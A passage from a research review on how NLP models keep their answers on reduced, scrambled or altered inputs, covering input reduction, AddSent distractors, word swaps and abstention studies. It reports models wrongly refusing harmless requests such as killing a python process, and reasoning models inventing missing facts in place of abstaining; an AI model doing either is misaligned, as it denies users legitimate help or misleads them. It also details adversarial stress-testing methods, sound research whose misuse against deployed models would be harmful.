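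The printed examples vary in how well they preserve meaning. "Final frontier" became "ultimate frontier", which is harmless, but in other texts "the" became "per", and "Melbourne" became the name of another Australian city. How much the city swap matters depends on the task. It makes a news report false, but it doesn't change the topic of a sports report, so a topic classifier that changes its label because of the swap has made a real error.

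## Deleting words while the label stays the same

Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction in 2018 to look for undersensitivity. The procedure deletes the least important words of a text one by one while the model's prediction stays the same. In their experiments, this often left only one or two words, such as "did", that gave no reason for the label, although one would expect the words that justify it to remain.

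### Scoring and deleting words

The procedure needs a measure of importance. Suppose a model gives the label y to a text x with confidence f(y | x), and let x₋ᵢ be the same text without its i-th word. The leave-one-out importance of that word is

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

A word scores 0.30 if deleting it lowers the model's confidence in the label y from 0.90 to 0.60. It scores below zero if deleting it raises the confidence, and input reduction deletes such words first. The label y is the model's own prediction, and the procedure doesn't use the correct label. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) applies the same idea to single words in the prompts of large language models but discards the sign, so a word counts as influential whether removing it makes the model's response less likely or more likely. Input reduction needs the sign to determine the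 order of deletion.

To avoid the one run per word that exact scoring needs, Feng and colleagues used a gradient estimate, which follows from the formula for HotFlip. Deleting a word is roughly like swapping it for one whose embedding is zero. The confidence then changes by about (0 − eᵢ) times the gradient of the confidence with respect to eᵢ. Reversing the sign gives

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x)/∂eᵢ

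In the toy model that classified "The acting was fine", the embedding of "fine" is (1, 1) and the gradient of the confidence there is (0.39, 0.20), so the estimated importance is 0.59. Setting the embedding to zero lowers the confidence from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. The estimate is too high, but input reduction uses only the ranking of the words. In the 2018 experiments, the estimate gave the same words for removal as exact scoring.

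The basic loop has four steps.

1. Run the model on the full text and record its label.
2. Score every remaining word for that label.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model on the shorter text.
4. If the label is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

On SQuAD, where the "label" is a span of the paragraph, the model has to pick exactly the same span each time.

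The loop scores the words again after each deletion because a word's importance depends on which other words remain. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) give the same reason in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* for a similar loop that shortens the written reasoning of language models. Their loop removes the token whose deletion lowers the probability of the text least, and it stops at a chosen length instead of when the label changes.

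A single path of deletions can miss a shorter text that would also have kept the label. To find the shortest ones, Feng and colleagues added a beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. From each version it may delete any of the b least important words, provided the label survives. With L words left,

b = max(1, min(5, L − 3))

The beam size is five for texts of eight or more words, three for texts of six, and one for texts of four or fewer. Larger beams gave comparable results. The beam search often ends with several reduced inputs of the same minimum length.

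The TextAttack library's version of input reduction does not use beam search and does not delete common function words. It cannot reduce a question to "did" alone, so its output lengths are not comparable with the 2018 figures.

### From a valid question to "did practice Super?"

One SQuAD example in the 2018 paper is a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. According to the paragraph, the Broncos practised at Stanford University and their opponents, the Panthers, practised at San Jose State. The model predicts the first and last words of its answer separately, so each line of the path has two confidences. The last column gives their product, which is the model's score for the span.

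| Word just deleted | Remaining question | First word | Last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
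| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable because a reader can no longer tell which of the two teams it is about, yet the model's confidence in "Stanford University" does not change. That confidence is highest after four deletions, at "Where did practice the Super?", and finally falls when "Where" is deleted, the only word showing that the answer should be a place. "Stanford University" is still the top answer at 0.20, because the many other possible spans share the rest of the probability. The paper's caption describes the confidence as high throughout the path, which is true of every line except the last.

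For the full question, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word of all. Feng and colleagues point out that one round of leave-one-out scoring would have been enough to expose this particular fault, since "Broncos" would have received a low score. Input reduction adds something in the cases where the first round of scores looks sensible and the model goes wrong only after a few deletions. (The scores themselves can also shift sharply from one deletion to the next, which is a problem for explanations based on them.)

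### How short the texts became

The three main experiments used tasks with two inputs, and the researchers shortened only one input in each. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture.

| Task | Left whole | Shortened | Model | Average length after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | paragraph | question | DrQA Document Reader | 2.27 words |
| SNLI | premise | hypothesis | BiMPM | 1.50 words |
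| VQA | picture | question | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 2.30 words |

All three models date from 2017 and process words with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was standard before BERT. If every hypothesis keeps at least one word, an average length of 1.50 words means that at least half of the SNLI hypotheses ended as a single word.

Across the validation sets, the distribution of confidence changed little, moving down slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and up on VQA. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with confidence 0.78. With the question reduced to "did", it gave the same answer with confidence 0.91. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" was reduced to "Where", and a VQA question about the colour of a skier's backpack was reduced to "color", with the answer "black" unchanged. Feng and colleagues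 report similar results on two single-input tasks, sentiment analysis and the trivia game Quizbowl, but give no figures for them.

The individual cases are less uniform than the averages. On SNLI, the confidence in the "dancing" example fell from 0.977 to 0.706. The total probability the model assigned to the other labels therefore rose from about 2% to 29%, a substantial change even though the predicted label stayed the same. "Dancing" is also probably not a rubbish example. The premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, so a reader who had to label the one-word hypothesis would probably choose entailment. The model's answer, "contradiction", was right for the original hypothesis about two men but looks plainly wrong for the fragment.

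Other fragments support the label they received. One premise describes a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and deletion reduced the hypothesis that the man is wearing a blue shirt to "blue". A person could reasonably guess "contradiction" from that. But with the premise "trucks racing", deletion reduced the hypothesis "there are vehicles" to "are", and nobody could infer "entailment" from that word. The printed examples therefore include nonsense, sensible clues and at least one text whose correct label had changed, and average length does not distinguish between them.

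### What people made of the fragments

Feng and colleagues ran two tests with crowd workers, sampling 200 examples for each task that the model had classified correctly. In the first test, one group of workers did the task with the original inputs and another group did it with the reduced ones. In the second, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred.

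| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The accuracy figures are percentages, except on SQuAD, where they are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

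Human accuracy fell sharply on SQuAD, VQA and the entailment class, but by less than three points on the neutral class. People already had trouble with the full neutral hypotheses, and "neutral" is also the natural choice for a fragment that neither follows from the premise nor conflicts with it. A worker who chose "neutral" because a reduced hypothesis seemed meaningless would have been marked correct, so accuracy on this class is a poor test of whether the fragment still meant anything.

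Adding up the accuracies for the three SNLI classes removes the effect of workers favoring some labels over others. Workers who learned nothing from the hypotheses would choose each label at the same rate whatever the correct label was, so their three accuracies would sum to about 100%. The actual sum is 141%, compared with 208% for the original hypotheses. The fragments therefore gave workers some information about the label, though much less than the full sentences did. Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, which is too strong for SNLI as a whole but fits the SQuAD results better.

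The researchers describe the workers' preferences in the second test as almost fifty-fifty and conclude that the reduced inputs look nearly random to people. However, two of the figures are not that close to 50%. If each is based on about 200 votes, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the preference for input reduction on VQA would be more than noise, and perhaps also the preference for random deletion on the entailment class. This test is also less demanding than the first, because when both versions have only one or two words, workers may prefer one even if it doesn't contain enough to answer the question.

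The fragments mostly kept their labels when given to a different model. Feng and colleagues used BiMPM to produce 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, then gave them to the Decomposable Attention model, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. Both models had been trained on the same dataset, and the universal triggers of 2019 also transferred between SNLI models. The paper does not give the agreement rate for randomly shortened hypotheses, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on which words remain and how much on the two models responding similarly to very short inputs.

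### What the procedure guarantees

The procedure rejects any deletion that would change the model's label, so the model's accuracy on the reduced inputs is identical to its accuracy on the originals. This would be true even of a model that read exactly as people do. The contrast between the workers' falling accuracy and the model's constant accuracy is therefore partly built into the experiment. The experiment's findings are how short the texts become before the label changes and how confident the model remains.

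Very short reduced inputs don't by themselves show that a model is overconfident, because a classifier with three labels has to choose one for every input, even an empty one. Suppose a model responds to a meaningless hypothesis as well as possible, with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The label with 0.34 is still its prediction, and if that is the original label, input reduction will keep deleting words. The case against the 2018 models therefore depends on both their short inputs and their high confidence, and an example such as "did", at 0.91, is much better evidence than "dancing", at 0.706.

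The confidence figures also reflect a selection effect. Each step deletes the word with the lowest importance, which, with exact scores, is the word whose deletion leaves the model's confidence highest. The experiments therefore show that many texts can be reduced to a tiny fragment on which the model is confident, but not that it would be as confident on a fragment picked at random.

A test of whether a model detects missing words is fairer if the model can decline to answer. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) tested Pythia, a model that can reply "unanswerable", on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Many of these questions have no answer. Pythia replied "unanswerable" to 58% of the full questions. After Halbe removed about half of the words, starting with the least important, this rose to 72%, and accuracy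 fell from 53% to about 46%. Halbe considers this fairly robust. The increase is in the right direction, but "unanswerable" was already Pythia's most frequent reply by far, so the model may have defaulted to it without detecting that the question was incomplete. With no question at all, Pythia still scored 35.43%.

### The overconfidence explanation

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the way the models learn. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible, which means minimizing

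−Σ ln f(y | x)

over ordinary texts x with known labels y. The sum contains no term for "did" or "Where did practice Super?", so the model pays no penalty for being sure about them. Its confidence on such inputs is a by-product of weights that it learned for real sentences. Since nothing in training has taught it to lower its confidence on an input that fits no label, it doesn't do so when "Broncos" disappears, and the deletions continue into nonsense.

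On this account, reduced inputs are rubbish examples in the sense that Goodfellow and colleagues used for images. But unlike a picture of pure noise, which is far from anything in the training data, a reduced question may be one deletion away from a valid one. Feng and colleagues therefore call their examples adversarial as well as rubbish, and it is often possible to identify the word whose deletion made the question invalid.

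A more specific version of the explanation is that the cause is overfitting late in training, which Guo and colleagues had linked to overconfidence. If so, a model from early in training should behave more sensibly. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the DrQA model after each pass through the training data, and the earlier versions gave similar results. They concluded that choosing a better point to stop training would not solve the problem and that models need a training objective that accounts for uncertainty.

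This check is evidence against late overfitting as the cause, at least for DrQA, the only model tested this way. It is weaker evidence for the general explanation, because the early versions were also trained by maximum likelihood. A direct test has to change the training objective, as the same paper does by rewarding high entropy on reduced inputs. The check also doesn't rule out that the fragments carry real information about the label that people overlook.

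Correcting the model's confidence after training would not help much. Temperature scaling divides the logits for every input by the same constant, so it cannot lower confidence specifically on fragments such as "did", and any fragment that kept the full question's label before scaling would still keep it afterwards.

### Deletion tests on newer language models

No one appears to have published a run of the 2018 input reduction procedure on a language model released in 2025 or 2026. Several recent papers delete words from prompts, but each leaves out part of the procedure, usually measuring confidence.

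The nearest relative concerns refusals. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, study harmless requests that a language model wrongly refuses, and search for the smallest part of the prompt that still produces a refusal. They use delta debugging, a method from software testing that needs only the model's output:

1. The program splits the text into parts and tests whether any part alone still produces the refusal.
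2. If none does, it tries leaving out one part at a time.
3. If that fails too, it repeats the tests with smaller parts, and it stops when no single remaining part can go without losing the refusal.

The basic input reduction loop stops when deleting the lowest-ranked word changes the label, even if deleting another word would have left the label unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", an ordinary programming question that shrinks to "kill". The model is undersensitive here, much as DrQA is, because its decision does not depend on the words that make the request harmless. But a human reader can see from "kill" why the model made the mistake, which isn't possible with "did". Refusals in this set-up also come without a probability, so the result can't show whether the model is overconfident.

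In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied delta debugging to a worked example in a prompt. The example shows the model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas, and new requests follow it. They shortened only the example, and accepted a deletion only if the formulas for the new requests came out the same on two runs. Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could remove 65.3% of the example's characters on average, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. Identifiers and logical notation survived more often than prose, so the shortened example still showed the required format. All runs used the same 1,749-character example, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about prompts in general.

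The prompts that Alfageeh and colleagues reduced also worked less reliably on other models than the SNLI fragments had. They tested each of six models' reduced prompts on the other five, with random sampling switched off. Of the 30 pairings, 22 produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. The prompt reduced by Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other models. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that very aggressive deletion leaves a text that suits only the model that guided the deletion. However, their models had to produce whole formulas, which are much easier to get wrong than one label out of three.

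Other researchers cut prompts by a fixed rule and then measure accuracy. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from which a program had removed whole word classes. The mildest filter removed words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and a stricter one left only nouns and numbers. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, to single digits in the worst cases. Unlike input reduction, this program never checks whether the answer has stayed the same, so its deletions can make current models get questions wrong that they would otherwise get right. Milder cuts can be harmless if the words are chosen better. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) keeps the tokens with the highest importance scores, and reports that most models performed as well as before on four tasks after 20% of the prompt was removed.

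However, importance scores do not always show which words to delete. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, found that pruning the worked examples in a prompt into apparent gibberish could raise accuracy across a whole dataset. None of the existing scoring methods they tried reliably identified the tokens to remove, so they used an evolutionary search instead.

A more recent experiment, which removes information in another way, gives some support to the overconfidence explanation. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) gave SQuAD questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and removed increasing amounts of the accompanying paragraph while leaving the question whole. He sampled ten answers at each step and took the share of the most frequent answer as the model's confidence. In a subset of 148 questions that depended heavily on the paragraph, accuracy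 fell to 0.05 without it, but confidence fell only to 0.52. The accuracy is low by design, because van Buuren selected these questions partly for their large loss of accuracy. But he also excluded questions on which the model kept giving the same answer without the paragraph, so the selection does not explain the high confidence.

GPT-4o-mini responded to the missing text, unlike DrQA after the loss of "Broncos". The entropy of its answers rose as the paragraph got shorter, and tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than confidence did. Of the 400 questions in the full sample, the model answered 175 correctly with the paragraph but gave a spread of different answers without it. It answered another 41, about one in ten, correctly with the paragraph but gave the same wrong answer almost every time without it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for, it answered "American Football Conference"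 with the paragraph about the Super Bowl and settled on the Asian Football Confederation without it. That is a sensible reading of an ambiguous question. The questions in this experiment were also all intact English sentences, so the result doesn't show how the model would treat a question cut down to "did".

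## Altered and scrambled text that keeps its label

Input reduction uses the model's scores to choose which words to delete, so it changes each text differently and usually leaves a fragment. Other researchers fix a rule in advance, such as swapping a name or sorting the words alphabetically, then apply it across a test set and count how often the model's prediction stays the same. Some of these rules produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, so it is clear how the model should respond, unlike with a fragment such as "did".

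### A sentence that resembles the question

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence shares many words with the question but does not answer it, so the correct answer stays the same. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

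1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with close neighbours in embedding space. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program works out what type of answer the question has and takes a fake answer of that type from a fixed list. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
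4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer.

The program then tries the surviving sentences on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Across sixteen published models from 2016 and 2017, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When Jia and Liang instead added one approved sentence at random, without consulting the model, the average still fell to 46.6, so most of the drop did not depend on choosing the worst sentence.

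People's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent, but only to 89.2 with the random sentence. Jia and Liang attribute the larger drop to AddSent taking the worst of up to five attempts, since somebody is likely to slip in one of them. When people answered the original question correctly but the AddSent version incorrectly, 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence. For the four models Jia and Liang studied most closely, the figure was 96.6%.

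When an added sentence changes the model's answer but not the correct answer, Jia and Liang diagnose overstability, meaning that the model has failed to react to the difference between the added sentence and one that would answer the question. To a model with this fault, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" are equally good evidence about where Tesla moved in 1880. The changed answer looks like the opposite fault, oversensitivity, and Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, list these added sentences among the edits that expose it.

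The errors are consistent with models that mostly match words. One of the models, an ensemble of BiDAF networks, was more likely to still answer correctly after the sentence was added if the question repeated wording from the original paragraph. The question and original paragraph shared a four-word sequence in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. The ensemble also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the overlap between the question and the added sentence.

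Jia and Liang also dropped the requirement of grammar. A second procedure searches for ten words, many of them from the question, that confuse the model most when they follow the paragraph. The results are gibberish, but they lowered the average F1 of four models to 6.7. (Retraining one model on automatically generated distractors mostly helped against distractors of the same form.)

### Altered questions that get the same answer

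Welbl and colleagues left the paragraph alone and changed the question. Their main target was a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset with more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, for which the correct response is "no answer". If x is the original question with its paragraph and y is the model's answer, the search looks for an altered question x′ that satisfies

P(y | x′) > P(y | x)

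The model must give the same answer with a higher probability than before. One version of the search replaces names with other names of the same type, and another replaces words with others of the same part of speech. The search keeps the five most promising questions after each round of replacements and stops at the first success. With six rounds and 256 candidates per question in each round, it runs the model at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 times.

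In one example, BERT answered "What city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of Australia?" with "Melbourne" at a probability of 0.63. When the program replaced "Australia" with "the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited", BERT still answered "Melbourne", and the probability rose to 0.75.

Name swaps succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa, excluding cases where the model had already predicted "no answer". Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on up to 95% for BERT. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful examples of each kind and found that 84% of the name swaps, but only 51% of the part-of-speech swaps, gave a proper question that needed a different answer or had none. The rest contained grammatical errors, made no sense or still had the same correct answer, as when "annual" became "every year". Applying the 84% to BERT's 54.7% suggests that name swaps produced a valid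 successful attack on about 46% of questions. This estimate is probably a little low, since the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid question later.

These worst-case figures count a question if at least one of the many replacements the program tried worked, so they don't mean that BERT ignores names in half of all questions. Welbl and colleagues note that a randomly chosen different input usually changes the answer, and that searching a large collection of existing questions rarely produced a successful attack. The gain in probability was also often small. One answer went from 0.59 to 0.61, and the average rose from 72.9% to 78.2%. The questions for which no replacement worked had started at an average of 83.8%. The criterion may partly explain this, because an answer that already has a probability of 0.99 has little room to increase.

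"What" questions made up 56.4% of those that resisted and 42.1% of those that didn't. Welbl and colleagues suggest that other question words reveal more about the answer. "Where" indicates that the answer is a place, and if the paragraph mentions only one, the model can ignore the rest of the question. The DrQA example from 2018 fits this explanation, since the model remained confident in "Stanford University" until "Where" was deleted.

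### Nine ways to destroy a sentence

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, went further and tried to make inputs that no label could fit. They applied nine transformations to texts from five datasets and measured agreement, the percentage of examples on which a model's label stayed the same. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model on MNLI, where they altered only the hypothesis. It also gives the percentage of transformed sentences, sampled across the datasets, that crowd workers judged meaningless. The workers judged 8% of ordinary sentences meaningless.

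| Transformation | Effect on the text | Judged meaningless | Agreement on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | puts the words in alphabetical order | 94% | 79.1% |
| Reverse | puts the words in reverse order | 96% | 76.9% |
| Shuffle | puts the words in random order and separates all original neighbours | 94% | 79.4% |
| CopySort | replaces the hypothesis with the sorted words of the premise | 95% | 90.5% |
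| Drop | deletes the least important half of the words | 86% | 69.4% |
| Replace | replaces that half with random words | 91% | 63.0% |
| Repeat | replaces that half with one of the most important words | 100% | 49.7% |
| CopyOne | replaces the hypothesis with the premise's most important word | 100% | 80.4% |
| PBSMT | rewrites the text with a crude translation program trained on examples of a single label | 80% | 57.0% |

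CopySort and CopyOne discard the original hypothesis, so there is no reason to expect the original label to still apply. For these two, the last column gives the percentage of inputs that the model labelled "entailment", the label that such models tend to choose when the two texts share words. Random guessing would score 33.3% in every row.

One original hypothesis was "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past", which RoBERTa labelled "entailment" with probability 0.99. Sorting its words alphabetically produced "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the probability fell only to 0.97. Average confidence was 94.6% across all the transformed MNLI inputs, compared with 98.3% on the ordinary ones. A larger RoBERTa kept slightly more of its labels than the smaller one. ESIM, an older network, also kept slightly more than the smaller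 RoBERTa, although it processes words one after another and so might have been more sensitive to their order.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the transformations erase any information about the label, but another of their experiments is evidence against this. They trained RoBERTa only on shuffled texts and tested it on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was 84.6% on MNLI and 92.0% on film-review sentiment, compared with 87.3% and 94.0% after normal training. A model could not learn this much from shuffled text unless the words still indicated the label. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the wrong kind of evidence, which may be true, but the result also means that word order adds little information beyond the words themselves in these test sets. The crowd workers had judged only whether a sentence was comprehensible, and the words of an incomprehensible sentence can still favour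 one label.

In a second test, crowd workers chose the correct label for 35% of 450 transformed entailment examples, compared with 77% for the originals. The 35% is an average over nine transformations, weighted equally. In 100 of the examples, the program had replaced the whole hypothesis with words from the premise, so nobody could have recovered the original label. The 35% is therefore a poor measure of how well people label sentences whose words are merely out of order.

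### Shuffling both sentences of a pair

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, studied word order alone. They made 100 versions of each premise-hypothesis pair by shuffling both sentences so that no word stayed in its original position. For example, the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants" became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa predicted "entailment" for both the original pair and the scrambled one.

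Their measure is called permutation acceptance. Let aᵢ be the share of the 100 versions of pair i that receive the correct label of the original pair. Then

Ωₓ = the share of pairs for which aᵢ > x

They report the cases Ω_max, which counts a pair if at least one of its versions gets the correct label, and Ω_rand, which counts it if more than a third do. They also average aᵢ over the pairs that the model labelled correctly before shuffling.

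The table compares RoBERTa on MNLI with three imaginary models described by Sinha and colleagues. The first labels every scrambled pair "neutral", the second guesses at random, and the third ignores word order, so it gives each scrambled pair the same label as the original. The imaginary models' figures are calculated on the assumption that the three labels are equally common and that the third model has RoBERTa's accuracy of 90.6% on unscrambled pairs.

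| Model | Ω_max | Ω_rand | Average aᵢ, pairs first labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 48% | 33% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% |

A model that guesses at random would score even higher than the 98.7% highlighted in the paper's abstract, because its chance of missing the correct label 100 times in a row is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. Sinha and colleagues respond to the concern about chance by pointing to the model's high confidence on the scrambled pairs. The other two columns are better evidence of undersensitivity. On pairs that RoBERTa had first labelled correctly, about seven in ten shuffled versions kept the correct label, more than twice the rate for guessing. The other three in ten did not, so RoBERTa does react to word order.

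Shuffled sentences that kept more of their original neighbouring words together also kept their labels more often. But the versions with the least such overlap still kept their labels 66% of the time, so surviving phrases explain only part of the result.

Two experts in textual entailment labelled 200 shuffled pairs, and one was right on 58.1% and the other on 37.8%. Sinha and colleagues had selected only shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design when they reported that the experts did much worse. RoBERTa had labelled half of the pairs correctly before shuffling and the other half incorrectly. On average, it labelled 70.7% of shuffled versions correctly for the first kind of pair and 38.3% for the second. The midpoint, 54.5%, is a rough estimate of its score on unselected versions of these pairs. One expert matched that estimate and the other did much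 worse. The better expert also scored well above the 33% expected from guessing, so at least one reader could find evidence for the label in scrambled words.

### When no label fits

Gupta and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both tested networks that had to choose one label from a fixed list, as the entailment model did in the input reduction experiments. They disagree about whether even "neutral" suits a scrambled hypothesis. Sinha and colleagues think formal theories of meaning would predict that label, while Gupta and colleagues reject it because the scrambled words aren't a sentence, let alone an unrelated one.

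As with input reduction, the label may stay the same because the model has to choose one, but that requirement doesn't explain why its confidence stays high. It also doesn't explain the results of the other two experiments, because Jia and Liang's paragraphs still contained the correct answer and the BERT model of Welbl and colleagues could predict "no answer".

Welbl and colleagues also ran a comparison that suggests how much an option to decline can help. A short search, with one round and 32 candidate names, succeeded on 70% of questions when they trained the model on the original SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, and on 34% when they trained it on SQuAD 2.0. The second model had both the option to decline and thousands of examples of when to use it, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The RoBERTa that Gupta and colleagues trained with an extra "invalid" label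 also had such examples, and it rejected 97% of the transformed MNLI inputs.

Offering the option without that training may have less effect. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. The best model tested, GPT-4o from 2024, chose it 38.2% of the time and picked a wrong answer in the rest. However, the questions still contained all their facts. A model might have enough information to reach the missing answer and then choose the closest one left, so these figures probably overstate how often models overlook a real lack of information.

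### Unanswerable questions for large language models

The forced-choice objection mostly doesn't apply to language models that write free-form answers, because they can decline any question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some came from SQuAD 2.0, and others were mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. It counted a response as an abstention if the model expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or otherwise avoided a definite answer.

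Models abstained on the unanswerable questions anywhere from nearly always to almost never, depending on the dataset and the model. Larger Llama models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing facts. A language model judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human annotations for 88% of a sample.

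*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested closed and open models and found that they abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. The same models did well on questions that had a solution.

Gu and colleagues also checked whether the missing information came up in the models' written reasoning. After they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on questions of this kind, its reasoning identified the gap in 77.8% of cases, but the model abstained in only 63.6%. In the remaining cases, it continued with an assumption that the question didn't support.

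The mismatch also appears inside the networks. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on questions that break a formal rule. One example asks for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, but models sometimes answered 0. Du and Hu recorded the models' internal vectors, computed before the first output token, and looked for a single direction that separates impossible questions from answerable ones. A randomly chosen impossible question scores higher along this direction than a randomly chosen answerable one about 94% of the time. The direction is almost at right angles to the one associated with refusing harmful requests, which may explain why the signal doesn't lead to a refusal.

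Du and Hu then added multiples of this direction to the vectors while the models were answering. In one test on code questions, the largest addition made Mistral-7B treat 35.4% of valid questions as invalid, while random directions had almost no effect. Language models helped label these responses, and no person checked every one. Du and Hu's main conclusions also cover only mathematics and code, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had reported a similar mismatch in reasoning models. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a network has failed to register a change in its input. The experiments of 2017 to 2021 measured only outputs, so when an answer stayed the same, they can't show whether the network had registered the fault.

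Some newer models are more likely to object to a bad question. BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, contains questions that sound plausible but make no sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to push back more than 70% of the time. According to Arena, a site that compares AI models, three language models grade each response and agree on about 80% of outcomes, so small differences between models mean little.

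The instructions in the prompt can matter even more. In a pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without instructions on how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 140 of 196 uncovered parts (71%), and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. A high rate of answering anyway can therefore reflect a model's default behavior, even when the model is able to hold back. The added sentence also led Llama to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

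## Whether meaningless-looking inputs carry usable information

A model's confident answer to a fragment such as "did", treated so far as a defect, might be based on real evidence in the fragment that people fail to notice. The model would then be right to use that evidence. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) argue in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that this at least partly explains such answers.

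A text carries usable information about an answer if a model answers better with it than with a suitable substitute. For a reduced question, the natural substitute is a fragment of the same length made by keeping words from the original question at random. If the model answers equally well with both, it doesn't matter which words were kept.

### Reduced questions from different models

Longpre and colleagues ran input reduction on DrQA and the pre-trained models BERT and XLNet, using six question-answering datasets. Pre-training did not make the reduced questions easier to read or much longer. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.5 words to 2.0 with DrQA, 2.3 with BERT and 2.7 with XLNet. In 85% of SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident in its answer to the reduced question than to the full one.

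They count these results as evidence against Feng and colleagues' overconfidence explanation, because Desai and Durrett had found pre-trained networks to be better calibrated than older ones. That argument is weak because Desai and Durrett tested ordinary sentences, and good calibration on those is little evidence of good calibration on fragments. The 85% isn't conclusive either, since input reduction always makes the deletion that leaves confidence highest.

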